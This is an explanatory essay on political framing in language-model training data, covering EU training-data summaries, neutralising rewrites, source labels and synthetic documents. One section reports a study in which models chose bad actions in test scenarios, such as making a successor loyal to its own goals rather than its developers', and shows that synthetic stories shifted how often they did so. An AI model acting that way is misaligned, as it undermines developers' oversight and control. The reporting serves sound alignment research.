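The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but it sets no political target for that data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template for this summary a "common minimal baseline". The Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary lists large public datasets, names the crawlers and gives the period of collection. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI companies get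 new EU template to disclose content* that companies must also give details of the top 10 percent of domain names, ranked by the amount of content scraped.

The summaries mainly serve people who want to enforce copyright and data protection rights. The duty to publish them began in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. Companies were slow to publish: in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider.

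The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

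A list of domains would show researchers which large news sites a commercial model was trained on, which most developers now keep secret. Researchers could then compare the number of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, although outlet labels have weaknesses. The list would not show how much news agency copy the training text included from other sites, or how often articles that said "death tax" went on to call the tax unfair.

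## Rewriting, labelling and adding training text

Filtering and balancing change which articles a model trains on, but every article that remains keeps its frame. A developer who wants the facts about the border shelters without the word "swamped" could rewrite the article. The developer could also label it with its source, so that the model can associate the wording with a particular newspaper, or leave it unchanged and add articles that describe the rule differently.

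### Rewriting sentences to sound neutral

Wikipedia supplied the first large set of examples for automatic rewriting. Its editors must write from a neutral point of view, and they often cite this policy when they correct a sentence. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected about 180,000 of these corrections. In one, an editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on". The researchers labelled 500 corrections by hand and found that 58 percent removed what they call framing, mostly loaded vocabulary.

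One of their two systems had a detector that gave each word a probability p of being biased and an editing program that rewrote the sentence. To connect them, the system added a learned vector v to the internal representation h of each word, in proportion to p:

> h′ = h + pv

This works like steering but acts on single words. A word with p near 0 passes through almost unchanged, while a p near 1 signals that the editing program should replace or delete the word.

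Pryzant and colleagues trained the system only on corrections that changed a single word. Its output exactly matched the editor's on 46 percent of 1,000 test sentences. Raters also judged its versions of partisan news headlines less biased than the originals, by about half a point on a scale from −2 to 2.

A neutral word can be less accurate than a loaded one. When Pryzant and colleagues made the system replace "massacre" in a sentence about the Lapa massacre, it substituted "incident". If the killings were a massacre, that edit removes a fact along with a judgement. They acknowledge that a better system would need to identify when a loaded claim is true.

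General-purpose models can now do this without special training, but they edit more heavily. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed. It also made many other changes and added more than it deleted, whereas the editors deleted more than they added. In 70 percent of comparisons, paid raters thought GPT-4's version was more neutral than the editors'. This may be partly because GPT-4 also improved the grammar and style, which can make a sentence seem more neutral than it is.

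*AutoJourn* (2026) reports bias reductions of 82 to 92 percent on a test set that combines Pryzant's sentences with new ones. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that marks biased phrases, explains what is wrong with them and rewrites the text. On 175 biased news samples, its two versions removed 58 and 61 percent of the bias, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. Radwan and colleagues warn that small models may miss subtle framing, and they recommend the tool as an aid to human reviewers rather than a final authority on neutrality.

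### Undoing a known frame

In Liu's inversion test, three models undid only 4 to 7 percent of the changes made to frame an article, a much less encouraging result. Liu had a record of every change, so the score did not depend on how neutral the rewrite looked. The table shows the share of changes undone (the reversal rate) for each kind of change.

| Change to the article | DeepSeek | Qwen | Kimi |
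|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative words | 4.7% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Grammatical prominence of the people involved | 6.1% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Order of the information | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

The models undid only slightly more of the changes when they had diagnosed the frame correctly (7.1 percent) than when they had not (4.9 percent). In one case, DeepSeek identified that the order of an article favoured someone in the story, but kept that order in its rewrite. Even in the most heavily framed articles, no model undid more than 8.5 percent of the changes. Letting the models reason before they answered raised DeepSeek's rate by 2.5 percentage points, lowered Qwen's by 2.1 and left Kimi's the same.

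Liu's figures may understate the models' performance. The models were not given the original article, and the framed version did not show the original paragraph order. A model could therefore choose a balanced order and get no credit because it differed from the original. The originals were also ordinary news articles, which presumably had frames of their own. Not having the original is a weaker excuse for leaving in loaded words, since a model can remove "swamped" without knowing which word it replaced.

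The score of about 0.84 for keeping the facts is uncertain for a similar reason. The program that calculated it compared words and numbers with a list of facts, so it may have counted some paraphrased facts as lost.

The gap between a reduction of about 60 percent and a reversal rate of about 5 percent probably comes from differences in both the texts and the scoring. Radwan and colleagues used samples that people had already marked as biased, and a model judged how much bias remained. Liu's changes were often subtle. Liu's measure is more relevant for training text, because a model can learn from patterns that a judge would overlook.

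### Frames that a rewriting model adds

A model can also introduce a new frame. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared how people and 27 models summarised BBC articles in one sentence. For one article, a person wrote that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

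Three OpenAI models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries was framed, and experts checked 320 of them. The experts agreed with 77.8 percent of the "framed" labels, but they also found framing in 16.3 percent of the summaries that the models had labelled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals:

> estimated share framed = 0.778 × share labelled "framed" + 0.163 × share labelled "not framed"

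By this estimate, people framed about 53 percent of their summaries of political news and 31 percent of those on health and science. Nearly all of the more capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many did on health and science. However, the experts checked only summaries written by models, so the correction may be wrong for those written by people. The models are also several generations old. Models with extra training on the BBC summaries framed less often, which suggests that good examples can reduce framing.

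Models change the meaning of a text even when they edit it in full and don't have to leave most of it out, as they do in a one-sentence summary. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. When the students revised their own essays, the changes were small and went in different directions. The models' changes were larger and mostly went in the same direction, even when the models were asked to make only minimal edits.

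Some of that shared direction is probably style, because the measure does not separate style from argument. But the examples include changes of meaning, often in favour of the cars. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

### Corpora that models have rephrased

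Developers already use models to rewrite web pages in bulk, for reasons unrelated to politics. Good web text is scarce, and a clearer version of a page can be more useful for training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, call rewrites a standard part of modern pretraining corpora. For general web text, they estimate that the best share of rewrites rises with the computing budget, reaching 32 percent at the largest budget they tested. FinePhrase, a collection described in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), contains 486 billion tokens.

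The instructions for these rewrites rarely concern framing. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) specified clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia. FinePhrase turns each page into a maths explanation, a table, a tutorial or a list of frequently asked questions. If the page is about the border rule, the model determines whether the list of questions starts with the full shelters or the detained children.

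If one model rewrites articles from many outlets, it may make the same choice each time. Suppose half the articles about the rule open with the shelters and half with the families. If a model rewrites 32 percent of them, chosen at random, and always opens with the shelters, the share that open that way rises to 66 percent:

> 0.68 × 0.50 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.66

Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens in real corpora, and the usual quality checks could miss it. *RePro* (2025) trains its rewriting model with a reward for staying faithful to the source, but a rewrite can keep every fact and still change their order. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found many paraphrases whose sentiment had shifted even though an automatic measure rated them as very similar to the originals. *Recycling the Web* (2025) lets the model change the content of poor-quality pages, and says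 this may add false statements.

### Naming the source

The second approach leaves the article as it is and puts its web address or the name of its outlet in front. During training, the model predicts the article with this label in view:

> L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | source, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The label can then account for some of what the model would otherwise learn from the wording. Suppose two invented newspapers, the Herald and the Courier, published the toy corpus of 1,000 articles about the same inheritance tax.

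| Outlet | Name used | Articles | In favour | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | estate tax | 525 | 420 | 0.80 |
| Herald | death tax | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Courier | estate tax | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Courier | death tax | 350 | 0 | 0 |

The totals for each name are unchanged, but once the model has the outlet, the name of the tax adds no information about the verdict.

Labelling helps only if the label is also present when the model answers a question. Without one, the model infers the outlet from the user's words. Of the articles that say "estate tax", 87.5 percent come from the Herald, so the probability of "fair" is 0.875 × 0.80, or 0.70. For "death tax" it is 0.125 × 0.80, or 0.10, so the gap is again 0.60. A developer could put a label in front of every question, but the answer would then depend on which outlet the label named.

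No published experiment seems to have tested whether source labels change a model's political stance, but several have tested their other effects. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90 percent of training. They left the labels out for the last 10 percent because a model trained only with labels did much worse without them. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model performed as well as an ordinary one trained on 50 percent more text.

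The labels also gave the researchers some control over the model's answers. The model scored 7.3 percentage points higher on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site came before the question than when the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, did. Starting with Wikipedia's address made its writing less toxic. Random codes improved training as much as the addresses did, so the benefit seems to come from showing which pages belong together. Gao and colleagues did not study post-training, so it is unclear whether a finished assistant would still respond to the labels.

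Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came closer to the question of framing by training models entirely on news. They trained some models on articles labelled with their web address, country and continent, and others on the text alone. They then tested the models with questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and named the country in the prompt. Among the larger models, with 3 billion parameters, those trained with labels answered correctly for both countries in 24.1 percent of pairs, compared with 21.4 percent for those trained without. For the smaller models, the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 percent.

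Most of the benefit came from the web address, perhaps partly because it identifies the outlet as well as the country. But labels could not make up for missing coverage. When the researchers left a continent's news out of training, the models predicted that continent's articles worse, with or without labels. Likewise, a model cannot learn about the families from a label if no newspaper in the corpus mentions them.

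A simple "left" or "right" label might work less well than the name of the outlet, because *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels sped up training but coarse ones did not. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that models trained with labels can be worse at inferring hidden context from a short prompt. That is normally a weakness, but it may be useful here, since a model that is worse at guessing the newspaper from the phrase "death tax" might also respond less to the phrase. Nobody has tested this with real political terms.

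### Adding documents with a chosen outlook

A developer can also counter a frame by adding new text. For each name in the toy corpus to appear in equal numbers of favourable and hostile articles, the developer would add 320 favourable articles that say "death tax" and 240 hostile ones that say "estate tax". This keeps all the original articles, whereas uneven weights waste much of the information in them. But few people write such articles, so a language model would have to produce most of the 560.

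The best evidence that added documents can change a model's behaviour comes from research on a different subject. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) studied whether text about artificial intelligence affects how a model acts when it plays an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, including news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well. These made up about 1 percent of the training text. For another model, they added documents in which the AI behaves badly.

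They then gave each model scenarios with a choice between a good and a bad action, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action. The researchers had written documents to match only the first of the two sets of questions.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
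| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The second set of questions is the better test, because each question in the first had about 2,800 documents on similar scenarios. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because the AI in these documents often considers the bad action before rejecting it, so the model learns about both. The effect looks large partly because 45 percent is close to the result of random choice. The unchanged model may have had only a weak preference, which the documents replaced with a strong one.

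Much of the effect remained after post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, versus 34 percent for the model trained on unchanged text. But the model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on unchanged text, so a document's outlook does not always shift a model in the expected direction. The researchers trained each version only once. The added documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

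### From AI stories to news

Tice's experiment shows that a small share of pretraining text can affect a finished assistant, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to news. The documents described how an AI behaves, and the model had to act as one in the test, whereas articles about the border don't describe the assistant. The experiment with Chinese state media is closer in subject, and its effect also survived post-training, but it did not isolate the effect of framing.

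One percent is also a lot of text for a single political issue. In Ceron and colleagues' sample of up to 500,000 documents from RefinedWeb, 514 took a side on restricting migration, or about one in a thousand. If documents about migration were added at 1 percent of the total, they would outnumber these by about ten to one. A political version of Tice's experiment should therefore try much smaller amounts. It should also include documents that present the same facts in rival frames, since an article that covers both the shelters and the families may teach a model more than one that omits either.

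### Evidence, cost and the writer's own frame

Source labels are the cheapest of the three approaches, because web crawls already record the address of each page. Rewriting can cost much more. Roberts and colleagues estimate the computation for rewriting and training together as:

> total = 6ND + 4MRD

Here N is the number of parameters in the new model, M the number in the rewriting model, D the number of training tokens and R the share of those tokens that are rewrites. The first term is the compute for training and the second is the compute for rewriting. If the two models are the same size, rewriting the whole corpus adds two thirds to the training compute. If news makes up about 1.6 percent of the corpus, as in the count of American outlets in RefinedWeb, rewriting only the news adds about 1 percent.

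Adding documents can require little extra training if the developer does it late. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from a final round of training on 1 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the total. Half of those tokens were synthetic. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on such documents throughout.

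Adding documents has the strongest evidence of changing a finished model's answers, but also gives the developer the most power to impose a view. Outsiders could inspect the added documents if the developer published them. Rewriting carries a less visible risk, because the rewriting model can introduce its own frame into every article it edits and replace the original variety of frames. Labels add no new frame to the text, but the developer still chooses which label, if any, the model sees when it answers.

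For news, the current evidence best supports keeping the original articles with their source labels and rewriting only loaded words that have an accurate neutral substitute. Using several rewriting models may not protect much against the bias of any one model, since the three models that edited the student essays came from different companies and still shifted the essays in the same direction.
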